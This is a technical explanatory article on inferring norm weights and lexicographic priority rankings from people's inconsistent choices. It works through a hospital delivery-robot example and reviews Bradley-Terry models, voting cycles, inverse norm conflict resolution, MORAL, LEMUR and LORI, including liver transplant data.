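# Combining inconsistent norm priorities learned from people's choices

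## Norm conflicts and the ways people's choices disagree

A norm is a rule of behavior that people can follow or violate, such as "stay quiet in the library" or "arrive on time". Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, add two conditions: enough members of a community follow the rule, and enough of them demand that others follow it. By this definition, queueing for coffee is a norm because people expect it of one another, while putting milk in the coffee is a widespread preference. People demand some norms more strongly than others, as phrases from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden" show, and most norms apply only in particular places. When the researchers asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene.

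A norm conflict is a situation in which no available action satisfies every norm. People often have to choose in such situations, and each choice is evidence about which norm they put first. From enough of these choices, a machine or a committee drafting a policy can try to learn a priority structure, meaning whatever determines how norm conflicts are settled. But the choices seldom agree with one another.

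For example, a hospital might want a delivery robot to carry medicines between wards. The robot learns from human porters, its demonstrators, whose behaviour or answers supply the evidence about priorities. Three norms matter: be on time (T), stay quiet (Q) and keep your distance from patients (D). At three in the morning, the short route passes sleeping patients and the long route makes the delivery late, so a porter has to break either T or Q. The robot observes which norm the porter breaks.

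### Weights and strict rankings

A priority structure can be either a set of norm weights or a strict ranking. Norm weights are numbers that give the relative importance of the norms. With weights, the robot adds up the weights of the violations on each route and takes the route with the lowest total. A strict ranking is also called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. With a ranking, the robot compares routes on the highest norm first, and looks at a lower norm only when the higher ones leave a tie.

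When the choice is between one violation of T and one violation of Q, weights and a strict ranking give the same answer as long as T has the larger weight and the higher rank. They can give different answers when one option involves several violations. Suppose lateness has weight 2, each disturbed bay of sleeping patients has weight 1, and the short corridor passes three bays. Arriving late has a total weight of 2 and going past the bays has a total weight of 3, so a robot using weights arrives late. A robot that strictly ranks T above Q goes past the bays, and would do so even if there were thirty. We therefore cannot tell from a log of one-against-one conflicts, however long, which form the porters have in mind.

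*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) defines the strict ranking exactly. Each rule assigns every decision a number, which is zero if the decision satisfies the rule and larger the worse the violation. Of two decisions, the better one has the smaller number on the most important rule where their numbers differ. Over continuous quantities, no single real-valued score reproduces this order, and any finite weighted sum lets a large enough violation of a lower rule outweigh a small violation of a higher one.

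Weights can reproduce a strict ranking when violations are counted in whole numbers and have an upper limit. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes how schedulers use weights that rise by a large constant factor from one level to the next. If no route in the hospital can break any norm more than five times, weights of 1 for Q, 6 for T and 36 for D behave exactly like the ranking D, T, Q, because five Q violations add up to 5 and five violations each of Q and T add up to 35. But if lateness is measured in fractions of a second, no finite weight on T is large enough, because a short enough delay can always add less to the total than one loud passage.

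*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) simulates a floor-cleaning robot with four weighted norms: keep the rooms clean (1), do not interrupt people who are talking (5), do not get damaged (200) and do not let humans be injured (40,000). At each time step the robot can suspend a norm by taking a penalty equal to its weight, and penalties shrink by 1% for every step into the future. In one run, the robot found broken glass that would damage it if vacuumed, and a human had a one-in-eight chance of walking in. Ignoring the glass for a single step carried a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while vacuuming it carried a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuumed. In another run, it could warn the human at the risk of interrupting a phone call. The penalty was 3.96 for the likely interruption plus 100 for leaving the floor dirty forever. The total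 of 103.96 was below the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot warned the human and left the glass.

A strict ranking with injury first and damage second would have led to the same two choices, but the weighted result depends on the discount. If penalties had shrunk by 0.5% a step, the dirty floor would have carried a penalty of 200 and the warning about 204, and the robot would have damaged itself to tidy a room that no longer endangered anyone. Kasenberg and Scheutz also sketched a mixture of the two forms, in which norms fall into ranked classes and weights decide only within a class. They left purely lexicographic ordering to future work. Lexicographic ordering has since become common in robot motion planning. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) calls it the most prevalent way of prioritising, and criticises weights for depending heavily on the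 scenario and being easy to misread. The example of the thirty bays supports weights, since few porters would wake a whole ward to save a minute.

### Fitting a weight by hand

Designers chose the numbers in the cleaning robot. The hospital would rather get them from its porters. Suppose it logs 20 occasions on which a porter had to break either T or Q, once each, and on 14 of them the porter kept T. The standard tool for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that T prevails depends only on the difference between two weights:

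P(T over Q) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w(T) − w(Q)))

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), equals w(T) − w(Q). The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the model in the late 1920s, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from a theory of choice in 1959. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces this history.

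The model can also describe how a porter decides. On each occasion, T and Q each have a pull equal to their own fixed weight plus a random amount, and the porter follows the stronger pull. If the random amounts are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a long upper tail, the formula above follows exactly, as *Ludometrics* (2018) shows for players in a game. This is a random utility model, meaning that every option has a fixed score plus noise and the option with the highest total is chosen.

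Fitting means finding the value of P that makes the log most probable. Fourteen choices one way and six the other have probability proportional to P^14 × (1 − P)^6. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives 14/P = 6/(1 − P), so P = 0.7, and

w(T) − w(Q) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.49. A fair coin would land heads at least 14 times in 20 tosses about 6% of the time, so the data are only weak evidence for T.

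The fit also doesn't determine how large the weights are. Weights of 1.85 for lateness and 1 for a disturbance fit the log as well as 1.35 and 0.5, because both pairs differ by 0.85. But the pairs lead to different choices in a corridor with two sleeping bays. With the higher pair, two disturbances total 2, which is more than the 1.85 for lateness, so the robot goes late. With the lower pair, they total 1, which is less than 1.35, so it goes past the beds. To choose between the pairs, the hospital would need porters' choices in conflicts where the number of violations differs.

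A third norm makes it possible to test the model. Suppose porters keep D over T in 15 of 20 conflicts, odds of 3 to 1. The odds for T over Q were 7 to 3, and in the Bradley-Terry model odds along a chain multiply, so D should prevail over Q with odds of 7 to 1, or about 17 or 18 times in 20. If D prevails in only 12, no set of weights matches all three counts, and the best fit is a compromise among them. The model also has trouble when one norm always wins. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that for a unique best fit to exist, a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. If porters never sacrifice D, no chain leads from T or Q to D, and the best weight for D grows without limit, which amounts to ranking D strictly above the other norms.

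### Why the answers disagree

Six of the 20 answers disagreed with the other 14. At least three quite different things could have caused this, and the fitted value would be 0.85 whatever the cause.

Perhaps one porter gave all 20 answers and wavered. Psychologists model wavering in two ways. Either the porter's preference shifts from night to night and each answer matches it, or the porter has one fixed preference and sometimes slips. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study of the same name, compared these accounts using data from 30 people who chose between gambles, with 20 repetitions of each of ten pairs. The original study had classed 18 of the 30 as having intransitive preferences, meaning preferences that run in a circle. The reanalysis left seven whose choices called for a model that allows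 circles. Shifting preferences fitted six people best and a fixed preference with errors fitted eight best, while the data for the remaining nine were inconclusive. So even 200 answers per person are often not enough to tell why someone wavers, and gambles are simpler than norms.

A person may also hold several priorities that each have real authority but do not combine into one ordering. Flanigan and Si (2026) call this internal pluralism in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Their example is a runaway trolley that will hit either a thousand strangers or the respondent's mother. Someone forced to choose may answer arbitrarily, and the answers then look like noisy reports of a preference the person does not have. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and related models are the special case of their model in which all the evidence reduces to one difference in scores.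 In their simulations, letting respondents report that they were torn or indifferent reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

Perhaps, instead, 20 porters gave one answer each, and 14 of them always put T first while six always put Q first. The six hold what voting theorists would call a minority ranking, a priority structure that conflicts with the larger group's, and no individual porter has a 0.7 probability of putting T first. A simple way to distinguish this from pure wavering is to put the same conflict to every porter twice. If each porter puts T first with probability 0.7 independently each time, on average 58% will repeat their first answer (0.7² + 0.3²). If the porters differ but never waver, all of them will. When the log mixes several types of porter, a mixture model can describe it by giving each type its own priority structure and a share of the population.

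This kind of disagreement occurs with everyday norms. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) asked people which object a speaker meant in household scenes governed by norms such as "clean items that are dirty". Annotators agreed fairly well on that norm but less on the norm that cleaning up hazards comes first, which is itself a rule about priority.

The porters' choices may also disagree because they had different routes to choose from. In the Bradley-Terry model and its extension to larger sets, an option's score stays the same whatever else is on offer, so adding a third option cannot change the odds between the first two. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people's choices sometimes violate it. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson offered one group a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, and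 the group split about evenly. When a second group could also choose an expensive camera, about a quarter took it, a quarter took the cheap one and half took the mid-priced one. If the scores had been fixed, the cheap and mid-priced cameras would each have been chosen by about three eighths of the second group.

A context effect is a change in someone's preference between two options caused by the other options on offer. The best-known example is the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy that is plainly worse than one option, but not plainly worse than the other, draws people towards the option that beats it. For the hospital, the decoy could be a third route that is as noisy as the short corridor and slightly late. No porter should choose it, but seeing it on the screen may make the short corridor look better. Researchers dispute whether the attraction effect is reliable. Rath, Srinivasan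 and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, review failures to find it, including a careful test with films. In their own experiments, the effect appeared with star-shaped figures, where the decoy was clearly worse than one option but not the other, and disappeared with rectangles arranged in a triangle. They conclude that the effect occurs only when people can see that the decoy is worse than one option but not the other. If the hospital's log omits the routes a porter rejected, a context effect will look like indecision.

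### Majorities, points and cycles

When porters rank the norms differently, the hospital may want to combine their rankings by a vote. Pairwise majority compares two norms at a time and puts first whichever one more porters rank higher. This can produce a cycle. Suppose a third of the porters rank T above Q above D, a third rank Q above D above T, and a third rank D above T above Q. Then two thirds prefer T to Q, two thirds prefer Q to D, and two thirds prefer D to T. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that it arises even though each individual's ranking is consistent. A single porter can also produce a cycle if their ranking changes from day to day. If they hold each of these three rankings on a third of days, then over a year they will prefer T to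 Q, Q to D, and D to T on two thirds of days each.

The Borda count, from Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a norm one point for each norm a voter ranks below it, and the norm with the highest total comes first. The resulting ranking never forms a cycle, but it can contain ties, and in the example just given all three norms tie. The Borda count can also overturn a majority. Suppose three porters rank the norms T, Q, D and two rank them Q, D, T. T beats each rival by three votes to two, but Q scores 7 points to T's 6 because nobody ranks Q last. If D is removed, T leads 3 points to 2, so the order of T and Q depends on whether the list includes a norm that no porter ranks first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that the debate over which winner to prefer remains unsettled after more than two centuries.

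The hospital could fit one set of weights to its 20 answers and accept the value of 0.85, fit one set per porter, or look for a few types of porter. It could also keep each porter's priorities separate and hold a vote at each conflict. The voting system built on Moral Machine data, a large collection of people's verdicts on driverless-car dilemmas, does this with learned models of its respondents. Only the first option treats the six dissenting answers as errors around a shared truth. If they came from six porters with a settled view, or from one porter who was torn, it is unclear whether the hospital should fit one priority structure at all.

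## Learning norm weights from demonstrated behaviour

The cleaning robot described above used weights that its designers chose, including 40,000 for a human injury. It is hard to say why that figure should be 40,000 and not 10,000. In 2018 the designers, Kasenberg and Scheutz, reversed the calculation. Their *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* presents an algorithm that computes weights for a set of norms from a record of someone's behaviour. For the hospital, this would mean recording porters on their rounds and fitting weights for T, Q and D without asking the porters anything.

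### The cost of violating a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz write each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Stay quiet" becomes "always, not loud". "Be on time" becomes "always, not late", if the hospital counts a porter as late at every step between the deadline and the delivery. "Until" can express norms that depend on the past. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) gives the example of a care robot that should help a patient from the moment the patient consents until the patient withdraws consent. The patient signals only occasionally, so the right action depends on the last signal, even if it came much earlier.

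They used the example to criticise inverse reinforcement learning, a common way to learn goals from behaviour. This method searches for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour close to the best available. A reward function gives a score to each action in each situation. In their simulation, the description of each situation left out the patient's last signal. The robot gave care without consent, or withheld care that the patient wanted, in 30% to 70% of time steps in each of 500 trials. A designer could fix this by adding the last signal to the description. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that the designer would first have to know which parts of the past matter, which is nearly the same as knowing the norm. But their own approach needs similar help, because someone has to supply the basic terms used in its formulas, such as "loud" or "consent given".

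Checking a trip against a formula gives only a yes or a no, and a porter who drops one tray should not count the same as a porter who sings all the way. The violation cost measures how much of a trip breaks the norm. Delete time steps from the trip until the remainder satisfies the norm, and delete as few as possible. The violation cost is the discounted number of deleted steps:

Viol(trip) = min Σ γ^t, summed over the deleted steps t,

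where the minimum runs over all sets of steps whose deletion leaves a trip that satisfies the norm, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

Suppose the short route is loud at steps 3, 4 and 5, and the long route is late at steps 9 and 10. With γ = 0.99, the short route's violation cost for Q is 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁵ ≈ 2.88, and the long route's violation cost for T is 0.99⁹ + 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.82. The weighted totals are 2.88 × w(Q) and 1.82 × w(T). A robot that minimises the total takes the short route if w(T) is more than 1.59 times w(Q), so a porter who takes the short route gives evidence that the ratio w(T)/w(Q) is at least that high. If the short route in another corridor is loud only at step 3, the threshold falls to 0.53. A porter who takes the short route there but the long route in the first corridor has a ratio between 0.53 and 1.59, which one-against-one conflicts could not show.

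The discount can distort the estimate when one violation comes much later than the other. If the lateness came a hundred steps later, its violation cost would drop from 1.82 to 0.67. A porter who still took the short route would then seem to weight punctuality more than four times as heavily as quiet. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

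### Working back from behaviour to weights

To fit weights, the algorithm has to predict what someone with given weights would do. It translates each formula into an automaton, a machine with a few internal states that change as events happen, to keep track of whatever part of the past the norm depends on. The automaton for the consent norm needs to record only whether the last signal gave or withdrew consent. The algorithm then combines the automata with a model of the environment, so that each situation includes the porter's location and the state of every automaton. In this enlarged model, the best action depends only on the current situation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a standard planning calculation finds the policy with the lowest expected violation cost.

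The algorithm in Kasenberg's *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (2018) converts the recorded trips into an observed policy over the same enlarged situations. It then searches for the weights whose cost-minimising policy is closest to the observed one, as measured by KL divergence. If the observed policy takes an action with probability p and the model takes it with probability q, the divergence in that situation is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the available actions. It is zero when the policies agree, and it grows as the model gives less probability to what the demonstrators did. Fixed-point iteration and gradient descent adjust the weights in repeated steps to reduce the divergence.

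The calculation takes a lot of computation because the planner can keep or suspend each norm at each step, which gives 8 combinations for three norms and more than a billion for thirty. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe the planner as quickly intractable even for moderately sized sets of norms. Fitting weights adds to the computation, since the planning problem must be solved again each time the weights change.

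The algorithm also needs the norms as input. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already built a search for them. It prefers short formulas that the observed behaviour satisfies much better than random behaviour would. One of their tests shows why it matters to compare actions and not outcomes. An agent kept trying to reach a good state, with a 1% chance of success on each attempt. The search found the right norm, "always good", in only two of 20 runs when it scored formulas by the states that occurred, but in all 20 when it scored them by the agent's actions. In the same way, a porter who tiptoes and still wakes a patient should count as having tried to be quiet. Fitting weights to a policy takes that attempt into account, because a policy consists of actions.

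### When porters keep T 70% of the time

Suppose the hospital gives the algorithm its 20 logged choices, 14 for T and six for Q, all from the same junction. A robot that strictly minimises cost takes the same route every time unless the two routes have exactly equal total costs. If the totals are unequal, the model gives zero probability to a route the porters took, so the divergence is infinite. If they are equal, the robot could choose evenly, and the divergence would be only 0.08. The best fit therefore makes the two routes exactly equal in cost, although the porters kept T more than twice as often as Q.

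A softer model gives a more sensible answer. If the simulated porter follows the Bradley-Terry model, with log-odds equal to the difference in cost, minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the probability of the logged choices, and the result is 0.85, the same as in the fit by hand. Gradient descent needs some softening anyway, because most small changes in the weights don't affect the behaviour of a porter that always minimises cost.

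The result also depends on how the observed policy counts repeated choices. In their 2017 search for norms, Kasenberg and Scheutz collected every action any demonstrator took in a given situation and treated these actions as equally likely. Under that rule, a 14 to six split and a 19 to one split both become even. The rule works for finding a formula, but a hospital that wants weights should keep the frequencies, because otherwise one careless porter could cancel the evidence from all the others.

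Even with the frequencies intact, the observed policy does not record who made each choice, so one wavering porter and a divided group of 20 produce the same weights. The 2017 paper allows several demonstrators only if they share the same objectives, and the hospital doesn't know whether its porters do. Kasenberg acknowledges that observed behaviour may be "a compromise between inconsistent normative principles", but merging the trips removes the evidence needed to tell a compromise from a disagreement.

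Merging also makes it impossible to test for wavering by putting the same conflict to every porter twice. If each trip passes two junctions like this one, the log already contains the results of that test, even without the porters' names, because only wavering porters keep T at one junction and Q at the other. The merged policy keeps only a 70% chance of choosing T at each junction, so it would produce mixed trips even if no porter had ever made one.

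The fitted weights would make the robot keep T every time at that junction. If one porter wavered, the robot would act like that porter, only more consistently. If six porters firmly put Q first, the robot would never act as they think it should, and they would have had no chance to object. The hospital never asked the porters how to settle the conflict. In effect, the robot follows whichever choice is more frequent in the log, so a porter who works more night shifts has more influence. Whoever wrote the list of norms also influences the result, since a norm missing from the list can't receive a weight.

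In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) learn the weights in temporal logic formulas from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations, and test their method on robot navigation and real Formula 1 data. Fitting the weights directly involves products of unknowns. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and leaves a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. The method guarantees safety because positive weights in this logic change how strongly a trajectory satisfies a formula, not whether it does. This guarantee helps when at least one option satisfies all the rules. In a norm conflict no option does, and the weights have to determine which norm to break.

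### One reward for each demonstrator

*MORAL* (multi-objective reinforced active learning; Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) instead fits a separate reward function to each demonstrator's trips. It trains two neural networks against each other. One imitates the demonstrator's trips, and the other, which contains the reward function, learns to distinguish the imitations from the real trips. The method assumes that, other things being equal, the probability of a trip grows exponentially with its total reward. A porter who keeps T 70% of the time would therefore get a reward function in which the short route scores 0.85 more than the long one. If 14 porters always kept T and six always kept Q, each would get a reward function that strongly favours one route. Fitting each porter separately therefore gives different results for wavering and disagreement, provided the hospital knows who made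 each trip.

In the second stage, the algorithm learns how to combine the separate rewards. It treats the combined reward as a weighted sum, with one weight for each demonstrator's reward function. At the start, every set of non-negative weights up to a fixed size is equally probable. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Train the robot for a while on the combined reward, using the average of the weights, with each set counted by its current probability.
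2. Show a person two of the robot's trips and ask which is better.
3. Raise the probability of the weights that predicted the answer well and lower the rest, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose the only candidate pairs of weights are (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), and all three are equally probable. Trip A scores 3 on the first demonstrator's reward and 1 on the second's, and trip B scores 1 and 3. Under these pairs, the probabilities that the person prefers A are 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23. If the person prefers A, the probabilities of the pairs become 0.51, 0.33 and 0.15, and the average weight on the first demonstrator rises from 0.5 to 0.61. This change is moderate because the scores are small. With scores in the hundreds, one answer could nearly eliminate most of the candidates, so Peschl and colleagues first divide each reward by the total that an imitation of its demonstrator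 earns.

The algorithm also selects which trips to show. From the pairs it samples while training the robot, it picks the one that should rule out the most candidate weights whichever trip the person chooses. This is the pair for which the choice predicted by the current weights is closest to 50/50.

For fixed weights, Peschl and colleagues prove that the trained robot minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences, one from each demonstrator's distribution of trips, whereas the algorithm of Kasenberg and Scheutz minimises a single divergence involving the merged policy. For example, suppose one porter cuts through intensive care on half of all trips and another does so on one trip in a thousand. Averaging their habits would send the robot through on 25% of trips. MORAL with equal weights would send it through on about 3%, because minimising the weighted sum leads to a geometric mean of the two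 probabilities, which stays low when either is very low.

MORAL gives a weight to each demonstrator rather than to each norm. The hospital would learn how much one porter's conduct counts relative to another's, but not how much quiet or punctuality counts. The rewards are neural networks, so the hospital could not easily read the norms from them either. Peschl and colleagues accept some loss of interpretability to get Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another.

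### What MORAL learned in simulation

In the first test, called Emergency, a robot has 75 time steps on a six-by-six grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. Its built-in reward function rewards only time spent at the extinguisher, and it learns the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations by a simulated agent that saved as many people as possible. A program answered the pairwise questions by choosing the trip that saved more people or, if the numbers were equal, the one with more time at the extinguisher. Weights can reproduce this strict ranking because both counts have upper limits. After 25 questions, the robot trained with MORAL saved 5.76 of the six people on average. An earlier method that fits one reward model to pairwise comparisons saved 5.62 after 1,000 questions, but scored only 12 on fighting the fire, against 40 for MORAL. The comparison favours MORAL to some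 extent because the earlier method had no access to the built-in reward or the demonstrations, though the researchers gave it the extra questions to compensate.

In the Delivery test, a robot has 50 steps in a 16-by-16 grid with 12 places to deliver packages, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and eight vases that break if the robot steps on them. The two simulated demonstrators disagree about what to do. One helps people and the other cleans tiles, though both avoid the vases. A program answered the method's questions by choosing the trip that came closer to a target ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, such as 3:1:1. Peschl and colleagues tested every ratio made from the numbers 1 to 3, with 25 questions each time, and most of the resulting policies came very close to the target.

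The demonstrators agreed on avoiding vases, and the robot learned this norm from both sets of demonstrations without being told to follow it. In a further run, the researchers removed the delivery reward and always preferred the trip that broke more vases. The robot still broke fewer vases as training went on, because no combination of non-negative weights can reverse a preference that every reward shares. This guarantee fails if even one reward ignores the norm. The delivery reward takes no account of vases, and the robot broke more of them when that reward had a large weight.

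Inconsistent choices become a problem again in the second stage. When the program answered 10% of the questions at random, the policies moved sharply away from the target ratios. As the share of random answers rose, they moved further away, but more slowly. Well-chosen questions with 30% random answers still produced slightly more accurate policies than randomly chosen questions with no errors. A porter who prefers T 70% of the time is noisier still, equivalent to someone who answers 60% of questions by tossing a coin. A program produced every demonstration and answer in these tests, so the results don't show how the method handles real people's inconsistencies.

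Peschl and colleagues state that a single expert has to determine the final trade-off. Fourteen porters who put T first and six who put Q first would each have their own reward, but the person answering the questions would decide how much each reward counts. That person could give the six porters' rewards almost no weight. If the porters took turns answering, the algorithm would treat their answers as coming from one person, and their disagreement would again look like noise. The method also needs a separate reward function for each demonstrator, which the researchers think may be infeasible for large collections of real behaviour. They suggest learning a reward for each type of behaviour instead.

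### Several policies instead of one

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches a set of weights to each comparison. The answer records which of two behaviours is better under those weights, or that neither is clearly better, so opposite answers about the same pair need not be inconsistent if the weights were different. This would suit a porter whose priorities shift from night to night, as long as the porter could say what they were at the time.

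*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with MORAL's separate reward functions. People called teachers compare short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the system fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. Unlike MORAL, it needs no demonstrations and keeps updating the reward models as the robot learns. It also trains six policies together, each with its own weighting of the teachers, rather than searching for one best set of weights. Each person affected then picks the policy that suits them best.

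The main experiments used four simulated tasks, including a running robot with one teacher who wanted speed and another who wanted to save energy. Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with a system that pooled all the answers into one reward model and another that learned separate rewards and maximised their average. Both alternatives performed poorly throughout training on every task. MORAL improved early on two tasks but later declined on one of them. Adikari and colleagues attribute the decline to MORAL's reward functions, which stay fixed after the first stage even when the robot behaves in ways that the demonstrations never covered.

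The comparison with the single-policy systems favoured LEMUR, which had six policies, because it scored each teacher on the policy in the set that served that teacher best. Each of LEMUR's policies also maximises a weighted sum of the teachers' rewards, so the poor results of simple averaging don't show that weighted sums fail. The fairest comparison is with the 2025 method, which also had six policies and pools the teachers' answers in one model. On a standard measure of the quality and variety of a set of policies, LEMUR was clearly better on one of the four tasks, and the difference on the other three was within one standard deviation.

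LEMUR's main version also receives each teacher's true priorities as an input, which a hospital would not have. Adikari and colleagues report that LEMUR still found good compromises with ordinary reward models, which lack this information. It also tolerated 15% of answers being reversed. The only human teachers were the researchers themselves, who each gave 200 answers in under half an hour.

Letting each person pick a policy works when each person has their own robot. The porters share one, and it can follow only one policy in the corridor at three in the morning. LEMUR would show the hospital what six compromises look like in practice, but someone would still have to choose one.

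## Strict rankings inferred from noisy medical decisions

The methods described so far fit weights, so enough small violations can always outweigh a large one. Some medical decisions don't seem to work that way. A clinician may refuse to let a patient's white blood cell count fall below a safe level, no matter how far the tumour would shrink with more treatment. A strict ranking can express this, but it can't account for inconsistent choices. If T ranks above Q, a porter who must break one or the other always keeps T, so the ranking gives zero probability to the hospital's log of 14 choices for T and six for Q. To fit a ranking to this log, the hospital must either add noise to the ranking or accept that some choices will contradict it.

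### A ranking with noise and thresholds

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) introduces LORI, a method that models a decision-maker's noisy choices using several reward functions in order of priority. Each function has a noise parameter α and a threshold ε, and a difference in reward well below ε seldom decides the choice.

Suppose a porter compares routes x and y on reward function i, and d is the reward of x minus the reward of y. The comparison can favour x, favour y or end in a tie:

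P(i favours x) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(d − ε))

P(i favours y) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(−d − ε))

A tie has the remaining probability. A difference exactly equal to ε counts half the time, and a large α makes the comparison almost free of chance. The porter moves on to the next function only after a tie, so

P(x over y) = P(1 favours x) + P(1 ties) × P(2 favours x) + P(1 ties) × P(2 ties) × P(3 favours x) + …

With a single reward function and a threshold of zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

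For example, suppose D comes first with a threshold of 1.5 intrusions on patients, T comes second with a threshold of one minute, and α is 4 for both. Route a has no intrusions and is four minutes late, while route b has one intrusion and is two minutes late. The difference of one intrusion is below D's threshold, so D favours a only 12% of the time and ties 88% of the time. After a tie, T favours b 98% of the time. The porter therefore takes b about 86% of the time, although D ranks first and b is worse on D.

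LORI uses gradient descent to find the reward functions and thresholds that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the recorded choices. It doesn't have to test each order of priority separately. Each reward function can combine all the measured quantities, and the fit determines which quantities dominate at each level.

The hospital's 20 choices are too few and too similar to determine how the porter ranks the norms. They fit a porter who ranks T first, with no threshold and α = 0.85. They fit equally well a porter who ranks Q first, with a threshold of 1.2 disturbances and α = 4.25, because a single disturbance then counts only 30% of the time and lateness decides the other choices. In a corridor with three sleeping bays, the first porter would still be on time 70% of the time, while the second would almost always take the quiet route. So the order of the norms, like the size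 of the weights, can be inferred only from choices in which the number of violations varies.

Hüyük and colleagues allow the noise to come from either one inconsistent decision-maker or a population whose members disagree. Their model treats both cases the same way, as does the merged policy of Kasenberg and Scheutz.

### Simulated cancer treatment

Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer patients. Treatment shrinks the tumour but lowers the white blood cell count. The simulated clinicians' first priority was to keep the average count above five, and their second was to make the tumour as small as possible, but they chose at random half the time. A simulated expert then compared 1,000 pairs of treatment histories using the same two priorities, with a little noise.

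LORI predicted 92.4% of 1,000 further comparisons correctly. A single reward function fitted to the same comparisons predicted 89.1%, and one fitted to the clinicians' behaviour predicted 88.1%. The researchers also trained a treatment policy on each result. Under the expert's criteria, LORI's policy was better than the clinicians' behaviour in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 65.7% for the single reward function's policy and 75.1% for the best possible policy.

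The test favoured LORI because the simulated expert followed LORI's own choice model. LORI's reward functions could also level off at a maximum, as the rule about blood cells does, while the single reward functions were plain weighted sums. Part of LORI's advantage may therefore come from the levelling off and not from the ranking. Its accuracy also varied by 2.7 percentage points over five runs, nearly as much as its lead. When the expert instead used a weighted sum, LORI predicted 96.9% of comparisons and the single reward function 97.0%, so allowing for a ranking that wasn't there lost little accuracy.

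In one simulation, efficacy came first for patients under 40 and avoiding side effects came first for older patients, and LORI estimated the age at which the priority changes. In another, an agent had ten ranked criteria, and LORI's predictions stopped improving once it used seven. The lowest criteria matter only when the options tie on all the others, so they have almost no effect on the choices. A hospital with a long list of norms can expect to learn the order of only the highest-ranked ones.

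### Real liver transplants

The second application used records of liver transplants in the United States. When a patient received a liver, the researchers counted this as a preference for that patient over the other waiting patients. The records covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers, which produced 2,450,718 preferences. For each patient, the researchers estimated need, which is greater the fewer days the patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit, which is the number of days the liver would add to the patient's life.

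A single reward function gave a weight of 0.0086 to each day of benefit and 0.0137 to each day of need. A day of need was therefore worth about 1.6 days of benefit, at any distance. LORI found two functions:

r₁ = 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with a threshold of 0.8944

r₂ = 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with a threshold of 1.8830

Need ranks first and benefit second. Dividing each threshold by the main weight shows that a difference in need usually starts to count at about 65 days and a difference in benefit at about 34 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days, so the patient in greater need is guaranteed the liver.

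But the fitted noise is too large for a guarantee. If one patient's need is greater by 65 days and the other would benefit far more, the model gives each the liver about half the time. If two patients have equal need and one would gain 200 more days, that patient gets the liver only 71% of the time, because the noise often makes one patient's need seem greater. The researchers did not report how well either model predicts new allocations, so it isn't clear how much of the noise is real.

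The ranking also partly reflects a written rule. The American system offers each liver to patients according to a score of how ill they are, and clinicians may then refuse the offer and wait for a more suitable organ. Hüyük and colleagues point out that this procedure puts need before benefit. The fitted ranking may describe the procedure well, but it is weak evidence of how the clinicians themselves would rank need and benefit.

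### A cycle without noise

Thresholds have a further consequence, which doesn't depend on noise at all. Suppose a porter puts D before T, but D decides only when two routes differ by more than one intrusion. Otherwise the porter takes the route that is less late. There are three routes:

| Route | Intrusions | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 4 |
| b | 1 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 0 |

Routes a and b differ by one intrusion, so they are ranked by lateness and b beats a. Routes b and c also differ by one intrusion, so c beats b. Routes a and c differ by two intrusions, so they are ranked by D and a beats c.

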